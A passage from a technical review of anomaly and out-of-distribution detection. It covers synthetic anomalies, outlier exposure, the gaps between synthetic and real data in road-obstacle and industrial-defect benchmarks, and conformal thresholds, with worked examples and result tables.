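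Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) worked out the theory behind this approach in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. The engineer chooses a *reference distribution* μ and a level ρ. An input x counts as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, where h is the density of normal data relative to μ. In the example, h(x) = p(x)/0.05.

To find these inputs, the engineer trains a classifier to separate normal data from samples of μ, giving the normal data a weight of s = 1/(1 + ρ). The ideal classifier accepts x if

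s h(x) / [s h(x) + 1 − s] > 1/2,

which is the same as h(x) > ρ. Equal weights correspond to ρ = 1. Reducing the weight of the noise to a tenth of the normal data's weight moves the boundaries in the example to ±2.96 and lowers the false alarm rate from 4.2% to 0.3%.

This approach lets engineers use ordinary classification algorithms for anomaly detection. Steinwart and colleagues proved that a version of the support vector machine approaches the lowest possible classification error as the amount of data grows. The approach also lets engineers compare detectors without any real failures, by measuring how many held-out normal inputs each one flags and how many samples of μ it accepts.

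However, the method's usefulness depends on the choice of μ. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a detector can separate normal data from samples from μ almost perfectly and still do badly on real network intrusions, because intrusions need not follow μ. With a uniform μ, the method finds regions where normal data has low density, so its results also depend on the choice of coordinates.

Their largest experiment used 12 measurements of a computer's outgoing network traffic, taken hourly for 16 months. The new method and a mixture of Gaussians did much better than a single Gaussian or an existing support vector method at nearly all values of ρ. But the test included no labelled attacks, so this result measures how well the methods separated the traffic data from uniform noise.

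Lau and colleagues extend the theory to training sets that contain both known failures and uniform noise. The combined failure density is a weighted average of their densities, so it never falls to zero. The table shows what an ideal classifier would do in the sensor example with equal numbers of normal and failure examples. The novel failures have mean −4 and variance 1.

| Failures used in training | Readings accepted | False alarm rate | Known failures caught | Novel failures caught |
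|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Below 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | Almost none |
| Uniform noise | −2.04 to 2.04 | 4.2% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Half of each | −2.35 to 2.01 | 3.1% | 97.7% | 95.0% |

A detector trained on the mixture catches both known and novel failures, although the mixture contains no examples made specifically to resemble the novel ones. The known failures still influence the boundary, which is closer to the average of the normal data on the side where they lie.

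Lau and colleagues also argue that noise makes the classifier easier to train. If normal inputs and known failures occupy neighbouring regions with no gap, the ideal output jumps from one label to the other at the border. No continuous function can match this jump closely everywhere, and their upper bound on the classification error becomes useless. Adding uniform noise makes the ideal output continuous, which allows them to prove that a neural network's error converges at the best possible rate. However, a useless upper bound doesn't show that the error is large without noise, and a steep continuous function may misclassify only the few inputs closest to the border.

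Adding synthetic anomalies to the training data reportedly gave consistent gains on five real data sets. It could improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies, and it also helped other classification-based detectors.

### Why uniform noise stops helping in high dimensions

Uniform noise works with one sensor because much of it falls near the normal data. In the example, about a fifth of the noise lies between −2 and 2. With more sensors, almost all of the noise falls far from the normal data.

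Suppose the machine has 20 independent sensors, and a novel failure moves one of them to −4 while the other 19 behave normally. Each ordinary reading adds an average of 1.58 to the log odds that the input is normal rather than noise, and the reading of −4 subtracts 5.92. The total is

19 × 1.58 − 5.92 ≈ 24.

An ideal classifier trained against uniform noise therefore labels this failure as normal with about the same confidence as the one-sensor classifier trained on known failures.

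Changing the threshold solves this in principle, because the ideal classifier still ranks inputs by density. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms on held-out normal data would catch about 70% of these failures. But a real classifier is trained on a limited number of noise samples, so it may not learn where the normal region ends.

Normal inputs in this example lie about 4.5 units from the centre, the failure about 5.9 and a typical noise sample about 26. Even with a million noise samples, the chance that any lies within 10 units is only about 2%. A classifier could therefore separate the training data perfectly by accepting everything within 10 units, but it would miss the failure.

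The problem is much worse for photographs. Uniform noise looks like coloured static, so a network could recognize it by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours, without learning what a nut looks like. The support vector method's guarantee applies only as the amount of data grows without limit. Steinwart and colleagues tested the method on data with 10 and 12 dimensions, whereas even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

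### Outlier exposure

Training failures for images therefore need to look more like real images. *Outlier exposure*, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2018, uses a collection of real images that don't belong to any of the known classes. The network learns to classify normal images and to give all K known classes equal probability on the outliers. Its loss is

average of −log p_y(x) over normal images + α · average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) over outliers,

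where y is the correct class of x, the sum runs over all K classes, and α sets the weight of the outliers. Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives one of them a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. On an outlier, this prediction has a loss of 4.15. Giving every class a probability of 0.1 lowers the loss to 2.30, the smallest possible value.

The detector can then use the ordinary softmax score, which also depends on a density ratio. Let r(x) be the density of the training outliers divided by the density of normal images. If the correct class of a normal image is never in doubt, the loss is smallest when the largest probability is

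[1 + α r(x)/K] / [1 + α r(x)].

With K = 10 and α = 0.5, this probability is about 0.96 when r is 0.1 and 0.25 when r is 10. The network should therefore assign low confidence where training outliers are common relative to normal images. Where both are rare, its confidence is again an extrapolation.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, using photographs from TIN-597 as the outliers. Detection improved on most of the six collections of novel images, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

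Outlier exposure also lowered the classifier's accuracy on normal images, with a larger drop of over 10% on images of known classes with a covariate shift. These included photographs from other collections and CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs. A network trained this way on photographs from another source may also make a low-confidence prediction for a dog photographed in an unfamiliar style. In a factory, the equivalent risk is a detector that catches more unfamiliar defects but is less accurate on sound nuts after a change of camera.

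A detector that does well on one set of novel images may do worse on variations of them. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator on house numbers and searched its output for the images that each detector rated most normal. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a network trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.997 on ordinary house numbers but only 0.620 on the images found by the search. Searching instead over rotated, shifted, resized and slanted versions of existing house numbers lowered the AUROC to 0.751.

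Such searches find worst cases, so these scores don't predict performance on house numbers in general. CSI, a detector trained without outliers, has a similar weakness. It did better than outlier exposure on the generated house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.893, but worse on generated faces, where it scored 0.484 compared with 0.736 for outlier exposure.

### An added "unseen" class

Another approach adds an extra class to the classifier. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs gets a third label, "anything else", and is trained on examples of other things. The anomaly score is the probability of this label. If the extra class has density q and the known classes together have density p, the score again ranks inputs by q(x)/p(x). Unlike with outlier exposure, the network can assign a high probability to an input belonging to none of the known classes.

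Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class meant for anything else. They then tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100. The network recognized bottles and cans as unseen because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had learned to recognize things like cups and skyscrapers, not everything outside the known classes.

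They conclude that the extra class works only if its training examples closely resemble the novel inputs the detector will encounter. A factory might meet this condition if its new defects are usually variations on old ones. But Li and colleagues point out that in autonomous driving, new objects can differ each time.

### Making outliers from normal data

Engineers without a suitable collection of outliers can create them from normal data. VOS, short for "virtual outlier synthesis", creates them as feature vectors rather than images:

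1. A classifier computes feature vectors for the normal training images.
2. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class.
3. It draws many random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least probable ones as virtual outliers.
4. Training then teaches the network to give normal features and virtual outliers different energy scores.

In the one-sensor example, the least probable of 10,000 draws from the normal distribution would typically be close to 4 or −4. In the 20-sensor example, it would be about 7 units from the centre, much closer to normal inputs than uniform noise typically is. The virtual outliers therefore give the network more information about where the normal region ends.

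Virtual outliers can differ from normal data only in features the network already computes. If dogs and cats have the same feature vectors, virtual outliers cannot be used to train the network to distinguish them.

Dream-OOD instead produces complete images. It learns a feature space that matches the text inputs of an image generator, samples unlikely points around each known class in that space, and uses the generator to turn them into images. Training on these images can change how the whole network processes its input, but the network may learn to recognize traces left by the generator instead of the unfamiliar content.

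For industrial inspection, engineers often create synthetic defects by editing small parts of normal photographs. CutPaste cuts a patch from a photograph and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph. A network learns useful features by distinguishing edited photographs from originals, and a separate density model of those features supplies the anomaly score. The score therefore doesn't have to treat every new defect as a pasted patch.

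DRAEM covers irregular areas of a normal photograph with textures from other images. One network learns to restore the original photograph, and another compares the edited and restored versions to mark the altered pixels. Both methods depend on small, local edits resembling real defects closely enough to be useful. That resemblance is plausible for a scratch or stain, but less so for a flipped nut, which has no altered patch with a visible border.

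Changing the whole image can introduce a different bias. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector that learns to distinguish normal images from perturbed copies. Two fixed random networks turn images into codes. A third network learns to match the first network's codes on normal images and the second's on perturbed images. The anomaly score for a new image rises with the distance between the third network's code and the first's.

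The experiment used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and celebrity faces as the novel data, and changed only the brightness of the faces. The table gives AUROCs for two versions of this detector and for a detector that compares two models' likelihoods.

| Detector and perturbation | Brightness × 0.2 | Unchanged | Brightness × 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks, noise | 0.010 | 0.577 | 0.950 |
| Random networks, blur | 0.053 | 0.554 | 0.917 |
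| Likelihood ratio, blur | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |

Whether trained with noise or blur, the random-network detector caught most bright faces but rated dark ones as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs. The likelihood-ratio detector did the opposite. Noise and blur don't change an image's overall brightness much, so the detectors learned little from them about how to treat brightness. A test using only bright faces would have made the random-network detector look excellent.

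Choi and colleagues therefore argue that detectors should avoid training outliers. Their detector, which used none, scored between 0.774 and 0.976 across the same changes in brightness. This is good evidence against relying on one kind of perturbation, but they didn't test larger and more varied collections of real outliers.

### Transfer to kinds of failure left out of training

A direct way to test transfer is to train a detector on one kind of failure and measure how well it detects others. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) did this with small pictures of clothing. The detector was trained on 6,000 images of tops as the normal class and 600 images from another class as known failures.

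They compared two related detectors. Deep SVDD trains only on normal data. It learns features that place normal inputs close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as its anomaly score. Deep SAD also trains on known failures, which it pushes away from the centre. The table gives the percentage of each class that each detector caught at a 5% false alarm rate, averaged over 100 training runs.

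| Test class | Normal data only | With shirts | With sneakers | With half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
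| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training on shirts greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, which look like shirts. But the detector then missed 71% of boots, compared with 8% before it had seen any failures. Training on sneakers improved detection of sandals, boots and bags, and hardly changed the results for other classes.

Ye and colleagues found that training on known failures did more harm to the detection of new kinds when the known failures resembled normal data. Their explanation is that the detector has to change its anomaly score substantially to separate similar classes, such as tops and shirts, but less to separate classes that are already quite different, such as tops and sneakers. Engineers can get some warning of this problem by measuring how similar the known failures are to normal data before training.

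Training on a wider range of known failures helped but didn't remove the risk. A detector trained on both shirts and sneakers worked well for most classes, but it caught only 5% of trousers, compared with 32% when trained on normal data alone. Trousers were relatively unlike both kinds of known failure.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in measurements of radio signals, where the failures were different kinds of misuse of a mobile network. A detector trained on normal data caught 99% of attacks of two wideband types and almost none of two narrowband types. Adding one of the narrowband types to the training data raised detection of both narrowband types to at least 93%, but lowered detection of the wideband types to 38% and 50%. When they added a wideband type instead, the detector still caught nearly all wideband attacks but only 3% to 6% of narrowband ones.

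The size of the effect also depends on the type of detector. On the clothing pictures, an autoencoder trained with shirts as known failures still caught 90% of boots, down from 98%, but only 7% of trousers, down from 59%.

These experiments use older detectors and treat whole classes of clothing as failures. More recent work tests real defects. For example, the 2026 flow-matching detector from the fabric tests was trained on either all kinds of defect or only one. That comparison measures the benefit of having examples of every kind instead of just one. To find out whether one kind is better than none, researchers also need to test the same detector without any defects in training, as Ye and colleagues did.

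They also calculated how many test examples are enough to estimate the difference in detection rate between two detectors. If a fraction α of the test examples are failures, the number needed to estimate the difference to within ε grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²). Halving the allowed error therefore takes four times as many examples. But the failures must be of the kind the engineer wants to test, so this method can't check performance on a kind that no one has collected.

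### When known failures help

A detector can learn from known failures which differences matter. In the earlier example of a network with 100 independent, standardized features, if a known failure raises the first feature by 3, an ideal classifier trained on that failure uses only that feature, while the Mahalanobis distance weights all 100 equally.

The next table gives the approximate share of novel failures that each method would catch at a 5% false alarm rate. The last column is for a detector that flags an input if either score exceeds its threshold, with each threshold set to give a 2.5% false alarm rate.

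| Effect of the novel failure | Distance only | Classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the first feature by 3 | 16% | 91% | 86% |
| Raises another feature by 3 | 16% | 5% | 12% |
| Lowers the first feature by 3 | 16% | Almost none | 10% |

If the new failure affects the same feature in the same direction as the known failures, the known examples help a lot. If it affects a different feature, the classifier does no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. If it affects the same feature in the opposite direction, the classifier does worse than random, as it did with the sensor reading of −4.

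Combining the two scores keeps most of the gain on failures like the known ones and most of the distance score's limited ability to catch others. Deep SAD instead trains one network on both normal data and known failures. Its results on boots and trousers show that adding known failures to the training can make the detector worse at finding unfamiliar ones. Keeping a separate detector trained only on normal data avoids that loss, but it means dividing the allowed false alarms between two scores.

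## How differences between synthetic and real data limit detection

A detector trained or tested on synthetic data needs to work on real inputs, but it can fall short in two ways. If synthetic normal data differ from real normal data (the *normal-data gap*), the detector may flag ordinary real inputs, which raises the false alarm rate. If synthetic failures differ from real ones (the *failure gap*), it may accept real failures, which raises the miss rate.

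A factory that makes metal nuts could have gaps between synthetic and real data in both its normal examples and its defects. Suppose its engineers train a detector on computer-rendered pictures of undamaged nuts because the production line isn't running yet. Real photographs will contain camera noise and traces of oil that the renderings lack, so the detector may flag undamaged nuts. If the engineers instead draw scratches on photographs of real nuts, the normal data will match at first, but the drawn scratches may not look like real ones. A normal-data gap can still open later, when someone replaces a lamp and new photographs no longer match the old ones.

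### A bound on the extra errors

A detector with a fixed threshold accepts some set of inputs A and flags the rest. Its miss rate on failures with distribution Q is Q(A), the probability that such a failure falls in A. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

TV(Q_syn, Q_real) = max over all sets B of |Q_syn(B) − Q_real(B)|.

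Since A is one of these sets,

Q_real(A) ≤ Q_syn(A) + TV(Q_syn, Q_real).

If a detector misses 2% of synthetic failures, and the total variation distance between synthetic and real failures is 0.3, it misses at most 32% of real failures. Similarly, its false alarm rate on real normal inputs is at most its rate on synthetic normal inputs plus the distance between those two distributions.

When the distance is close to 1, the bound is useless because it allows any miss rate up to 100%. This happens easily with images. Suppose real and synthetic images have 3,072 independent pixel values with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages differ by only 0.1 at each pixel. The distance is 0.04 for a single pixel but 0.994 for the whole image, because the small differences add up. A detector that ignores overall brightness might do equally well on both kinds of image, but this bound can't guarantee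 it.

The distance between synthetic and real data is never larger, and often much smaller, when it is measured between distributions of anomaly scores instead of images. But measuring it for failures requires real examples, and there are none for a novel kind of failure. Even with some real failures, showing that the distance is large is easier than showing that it is small. If a classifier can tell real failures from synthetic ones with 95% accuracy on an equal mixture, the distance is at least 0.9. If it can't tell them apart, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

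### When normal scores shift

Suppose the scores of synthetic normal data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An engineer who wants 5% false alarms sets the threshold at 1.645. If the scores of real normal inputs have a mean of 1 instead, 26% of them exceed the threshold. (The distance between the two score distributions is 0.38, so the bound would have allowed 43%.)

Suppose failures score 3 on average, also with variance 1. The original threshold catches 91% of them. Raising the threshold to 2.645 restores the 5% false alarm rate but catches only 64%. No threshold avoids the loss entirely, because the AUROC has fallen from 0.983 to 0.921.

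If whatever raised the normal scores also raised the failure scores by 1, the new threshold would catch 91% of failures again, and the AUROC would remain 0.983. But an operator who kept the old threshold would still have a 26% false alarm rate. A benchmark that compares normal and defective images taken under the same new lighting, and reports only the AUROC, could therefore show no problem.

### Where the differences come from

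Pasting an object into an image to simulate a failure can leave traces such as a hard outline, the wrong sharpness or colour, and a missing shadow. A network trained on such images can learn to recognize the outline, which real failures don't have. The review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) therefore argues that the important question is whether the decision boundary learned from synthetic defects transfers to real ones, not whether the synthetic defects look plausible.

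Synthetic data may also omit the conditions in which a real sensor works. Hodge and colleagues list conditions such as cameras that start producing blurred images, mountings that degrade and vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. These mostly widen the gap between synthetic and real normal data.

A generator may also be unable to produce some kinds of failure. For example, a program that draws scratches on nuts never produces a flipped nut. If 40% of real failures are of kinds that the generator never produces, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and synthetic failures is at least 0.4, however realistic the synthetic failures are.

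### Pasted and real road obstacles

Driving researchers have tested detectors on both real obstacles and ones pasted into images. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) started from a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a known class, such as road or car. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from European cities. A detector then had to give high scores to the pixels of unfamiliar objects.

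The synthetic test used Cityscapes photographs with animals, furniture and other objects pasted in. The real test used Lost & Found, a set of photographs of objects placed on roads, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The table gives average precision and the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels.

| Detector | Precision, pasted | Precision, real | False alarms, pasted | False alarms, real |
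|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.9% | 1.8% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Added "unknown" class | 45.0% | 10.3% | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| Bayesian disagreement | 48.7% | 9.8% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Feature density | 62.1% | 4.3% | 17.4% | 47.2% |
| Dirichlet network | 31.3% | 34.3% | 84.6% | 47.4% |

The feature-density detector, which fits a normalizing flow to the network's features, had the highest precision on pasted objects but one of the lowest on real ones. The Dirichlet network, which outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, had the highest precision on real objects, but someone choosing a detector by its precision on pasted objects would have passed it over.

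In this comparison, real obstacles fill about 0.3% of the pixels and pasted ones 2.5%, a difference that alone lowers precision on the real data. False alarm rates don't depend on this share, but they do depend on the scenery. Lost & Found shows small streets, industrial areas and car parks that differ from the Cityscapes scenes, so its results reflect differences in the normal scenes as well as in the obstacles.

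A second test by Blum and colleagues gives better evidence about traces of editing. In March 2019 they pasted objects found on the web into Cityscapes photographs. In June they repeated this with new objects and more careful processing, including motion blur, distance-dependent blur and different colour matching. The feature-density detector's precision fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, and its false alarm rate rose from 9.3% to 47.1%. The softmax score's precision hardly changed (17.7% and 17.8%), while the added class's precision rose from 52.9% to 56.8%.

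The density detector more likely did worse in June because it had partly been responding to how the March objects were pasted than because the new June objects were harder to detect. If they had been harder, the other detectors would probably have done worse too.

Test sets made only of real photographs have no traces of pasting, but their normal scenes can still differ from those in the training data. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) presents 327 photographs of 31 kinds of obstacle in eight scenes, where some of the roads are dirty, snowy or dark. The false alarm rate of a feature-density detector was 10.4% on Lost & Found and 46.4% on the new photographs. Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to the variety of road surfaces. A detector trained with outlier images had a lower false alarm rate on the new photographs, at 0.8% compared with 9.7% on Lost & Found.

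These tests scored only the road area. When Chan and colleagues scored whole scenes on another subset of Lost & Found, the density detector's false alarm rate was 42.2% instead of 10.4%. Many of its errors therefore probably came from unfamiliar surroundings rather than from the obstacles.

### Artificial and real industrial defects

Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, varied the source of the training defects while keeping the classifier the same. They trained a linear classifier on features from a fixed pretrained network. The products were reusable transport containers, which show wear and discolouration even when they have no defects. The table gives AUROCs on real defects.

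| Products | Synthetic defects only | With 10% of the real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Transport containers | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MVTec AD objects | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MVTec AD textures | 0.995 | 0.994 |

On textures such as fabric, synthetic defects were as good as real ones. On the containers they were much worse. To find out why, Wahyudi and colleagues measured how each kind of defect changes the features on average. If d_syn is the average change that a synthetic defect causes and d_real the change for a real one, the angle between them is

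θ = arccos [d_syn · d_real / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖)].

Synthetic and real defects change the features in different directions. The angle between these directions was 42° for textures, 65° for MVTec AD objects and 73° for containers, where 0° means the same direction and 90° means the changes are unrelated. When the real container defects were split into two halves, the halves were only 23° apart, so variation among real defects explains little of the 73°.

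Detection can get much worse as the angle θ between the synthetic and real defect directions grows. Suppose features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and real defects shift them by 3. If a classifier scores inputs along the synthetic direction, real defects shift its scores by only 3 cos θ. Its AUROC is 0.98 at 0°, 0.94 at 42° and 0.73 at 73°. Real classifiers don't follow this formula exactly, and three groups of products are too few to establish a general relationship.

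The failure gap also depends on how a detector uses the synthetic defects. DRAEM and two other methods that learn mainly from normal images scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the containers with no real defects. The linear classifier scored 0.65 when trained on the same kind of synthetic defect as DRAEM. Wahyudi and colleagues suggest that the first three methods only need synthetic defects that differ from sound containers, whereas the classifier learns from them what defects look like.

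*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a similar failure on MVTec AD's metal nuts. The detector placed synthetic defects in a tight cluster away from normal nuts, but placed most of the real bent, scratched, discoloured and flipped nuts among the normal ones. Its AUROC was 0.66. Adding one real example of each kind of defect raised this to 0.84, though those kinds were then no longer new to the detector. On hazelnuts, the synthetic and real defects overlapped, and the detector transferred well.

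The clearest evidence about coverage comes from *ISP-AD* (Krassnig and Gruber, 2025), which used data from a factory that prints decorative parts for cars. They trained a network on sound parts and artificial defects, then added a few real defects. The program that drew the artificial defects could produce small ones, such as scratches and pinholes, but not some large ones, such as strokes left by the printing blade. The table gives results for the hardest of their three imaging setups, whose test set had 74 real defects.

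| Real defects added | Real test defects caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 0.6% |
| 9 small defects | 66.2% | 0.3% |
| 9 large-area defects | 91.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 of both kinds | 93.2% | 0.2% |

When trained without real examples, the network missed 28 defects, 23 of them large-area ones. Adding nine real examples of small defects, which the program could already imitate, hardly helped, but adding nine of large-area defects closed most of the gap. The absence of some kinds of defect from the synthetic data therefore mattered much more than how unrealistically the program drew the others.

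In another setup, Krassnig and Gruber compared images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. Synthetic small defects were about as far from real ones (54 to 57) as two sets of real ones were from each other (54). The distance can't reveal a kind of defect missing from both collections.

The exact percentages are probably too favourable, because Krassnig and Gruber used the test set to choose the saved version of the network and its threshold.

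### Changes in lighting and background

Other factory tests use real defects but change the conditions in which the products appear. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) artificially corrupted MVTec AD test images in ways that included changing their brightness, contrast and focus. CFLOW-AD, a detector based on a normalizing flow, had an AUROC of 0.916 on the original images and an average of 0.571 on the corrupted ones. Another detector tended to mark the entire product or background as defective after changes in brightness or contrast.

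MVTec AD 2, the 2025 successor to MVTec AD, contains real lighting changes, with eight kinds of product photographed under several lighting conditions. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared each new condition with regular lighting on the same product categories. For two versions of one detector, the AUROC fell by the following amounts.

| Lighting condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
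| Shift 1 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| Shift 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Shift 3 | 0.067 | 0.025 |

These losses are modest, and the individual values are uncertain because there are only 4 to 12 normal images for each product and condition. But the comparison ranks normal and defective images from the same lighting condition, so it can't show how many false alarms a threshold set under regular lighting would produce in other lighting.

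Scores can fall much more when a test mixes conditions. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the detector MSFlow's score fell by 51.1% from the standard MVTec AD 2 test set to the one with mixed lighting. The score measures how accurately a detector outlines defects at low false alarm rates, so this drop isn't directly comparable with a change in AUROC.

Detectors' scores on MVTec AD also depend partly on the plain backgrounds in its photographs. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced these backgrounds with random textures, keeping the products and defects the same. Scores fell by between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, and the detectors' ranking sometimes changed.

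### More realistic and more varied failures

Generating more realistic synthetic failures can narrow the failure gap by removing traces of editing. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that pasted obstacles look unnatural in their surroundings, and instead inserts three-dimensional models into simulated streets with suitable lighting. The obstacles then fit the scene, but the whole scene is synthetic, which can widen the normal-data gap.

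de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, edited real photographs instead. Their program finds the road, asks an image generator to add an object there, and checks that the object appeared. It then blends the object into the original photograph so that the rest of the scene stays almost unchanged.

They trained three detectors on the same classes of object, with the objects either pasted in or generated in place. The table gives average precision on real photographs. The "varied scenes" are photographs from SegmentMeIfYouCan's other test set, which Chan and colleagues collected from the web.

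| Detector | Real test set | No added objects | Pasted | Generated in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2A | Lost & Found | 36.8% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| RPL | Lost & Found | 1.6% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| RbA | Lost & Found | 61.0% | 70.9% | 78.9% |
| M2A | Varied scenes | 93.0% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| RPL | Varied scenes | 53.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% |

Generating objects in place improved all three detectors by 8 to 11 points on Lost & Found. On the varied scenes, it did worse than pasting them in for both detectors shown. Realism therefore helped most where the real photographs resembled the training scenes.

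The choice of objects made a similar difference. When de Jorge and colleagues used the same generator with a different list of objects, which included wild animals and rubbish bags, RPL's precision on the varied scenes rose from 68.0% to 78.2%. Part of this gain may come from overlap that made some test objects less novel, since the varied scenes also include animals.

For known categories, well-generated training examples can work nearly as well as real ones. One network learned to outline six kinds of animal from generated examples alone. Its outlines scored 93.1% for overlap with the true ones in real photographs, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on real animals. This doesn't show that the network would detect a kind of object that wasn't among those generated.

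De Jorge and colleagues also used the generator to add *familiar* objects, such as cars and people, to their synthetic test scenes. A detector that only recognizes generated pixels would flag these too, so the test can reveal that problem. Engineers could do something similar in training by including edited images in which the nut is still sound and labelling them normal.

More variety helps only if it adds relevant kinds of failure. Wahyudi and colleagues tried ten types of noise and artificial pattern for shaping the synthetic defects on their containers, and none was reliably better than the type DRAEM normally uses. Matching the size and position of real defects didn't help the methods that learn mainly from normal images either. The score for one of these methods, SuperSimpleNet, fell to 0.42 because the matched defects were too small for it to learn from. None of the synthetic defects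 closely resembled the real ones in feature space, so it is still unclear whether greater realism would help.

### Pretrained features and a few real normal images

Features from a network pretrained on many real images can narrow both gaps if they respond to defects and ignore irrelevant changes. Krassnig and Gruber tested this for the failure gap by training five pretrained networks on the same artificial defects and measuring the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ResNet-18 scored 0.81 and ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 0.92. Adding ten real defects raised ResNet-18 to 0.91, about the same improvement as switching to ConvNeXt-Tiny. ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, scored only 0.74, so larger networks aren't always better.

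For the normal-data gap, an engineer can collect a few real normal images under the new conditions. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, use up to eight such images to correct a detector's features without retraining the network:

1. The network divides each image into a grid and computes a feature vector for each cell.
2. For each cell, the method calculates the average vector μ of the new normal images and finds the directions in which they differ from one another.
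3. It removes those directions from a test vector f. If V holds the directions as columns, the corrected vector is f − VVᵀ(f − μ).
4. It corrects the stored training features in the same way, so that the detector compares like with like.

Suppose two normal images have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, 3) in the same cell. Their average is (5, 2), and they differ only in the second feature. The method replaces that feature with its average, so a test vector of (9, 4) becomes (9, 2) and keeps its unusual first value. But a defect with the vector (5, 9) becomes (5, 2), the normal average, and the detector misses it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate variation caused by the new conditions from ordinary variation among normal products.

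The next table gives AUROCs before and after correction with eight images. AeBAD-S includes changes in background, lighting and viewpoint, while VisA has no deliberate change in conditions.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD-S | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.687 → 0.836 | 0.641 → 0.663 | 0.943 → 0.939 |
| AnomalyDINO | 0.717 → 0.820 | 0.717 → 0.735 | 0.953 → 0.937 |
| SubspaceAD | 0.709 → 0.858 | 0.736 → 0.881 | 0.981 → 0.982 |

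PatchCore uses features from an older convolutional network, while the other two detectors use DINOv2, a more recent vision transformer. Before correction, the DINOv2 detectors scored at most 0.03 higher than PatchCore on MVTec AD 2, and even that gap may come from other differences between the detectors. Correction with eight normal images raised all three detectors' scores there by at least 0.10. Han and colleagues report that competing corrections given the same images helped less, so the gain came from the method as well as the extra data.

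On benchmarks without deliberate changes in conditions, the correction had mixed and mostly small effects, such as slightly lowering two of the three scores on VisA. It also doesn't remove a change that affects all eight images equally, because that change becomes part of their average, so a threshold set under the old conditions may still be wrong.

Eight images are far too few to set a new detection threshold reliably. Even 150 can't guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence (*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, 2026).

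## Setting thresholds and learning from unlabelled deployment data

Normal inputs are enough to set a threshold that limits the false alarm rate, but estimating the miss rate also requires information about failures. Unlabelled inputs collected after deployment can provide some of that information.

### Conformal p-values

A *conformal p-value* turns any anomaly score into a number between 0 and 1. The engineer sets aside n normal inputs, called calibration inputs, that played no part in training. For a new input,

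p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

With 999 calibration inputs, 4 of which score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005.

Flagging every input with a p-value of at most t gives a false alarm rate of at most t, provided that the calibration inputs and the new normal input are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof takes three steps:

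1. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to be the highest of the n + 1 scores, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest.
2. If it is the k-th highest, then k − 1 calibration scores are higher, so the p-value is k/(n + 1).
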